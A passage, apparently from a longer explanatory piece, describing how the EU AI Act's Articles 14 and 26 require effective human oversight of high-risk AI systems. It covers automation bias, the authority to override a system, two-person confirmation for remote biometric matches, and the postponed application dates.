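Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses some of these problems by requiring developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The category includes many systems used in hiring, policing and education, so a European university that scored admissions essays with a model would probably have to comply. The Act probably would not cover Horizon, because it does not treat software that only follows rules written by people as AI.

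Article 14 mentions automation bias by name. The people who oversee a system must be able to stay aware of this tendency, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it in any particular situation. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although there are exceptions for some policing and border uses. This reverses the usual approval rule, under which people need a second person's support to reject the machine's answer.

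Employees who have the power to override a system may still be penalised for using it. Article 14 does not explicitly ban ranking staff by their override rates or demanding reasons only from those who disagree with the system. An employee could argue that such rules take away the authority Article 26 requires, but no court has yet had to decide this under the Act. Article 14 also does not require an overseer to believe a patient or applicant who disputes a score. It covers relying on AI too much but does not mention people who ignore good advice.

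These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as admissions and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a university's own rules will largely determine whether an admissions reader in Europe can safely disagree with a model.
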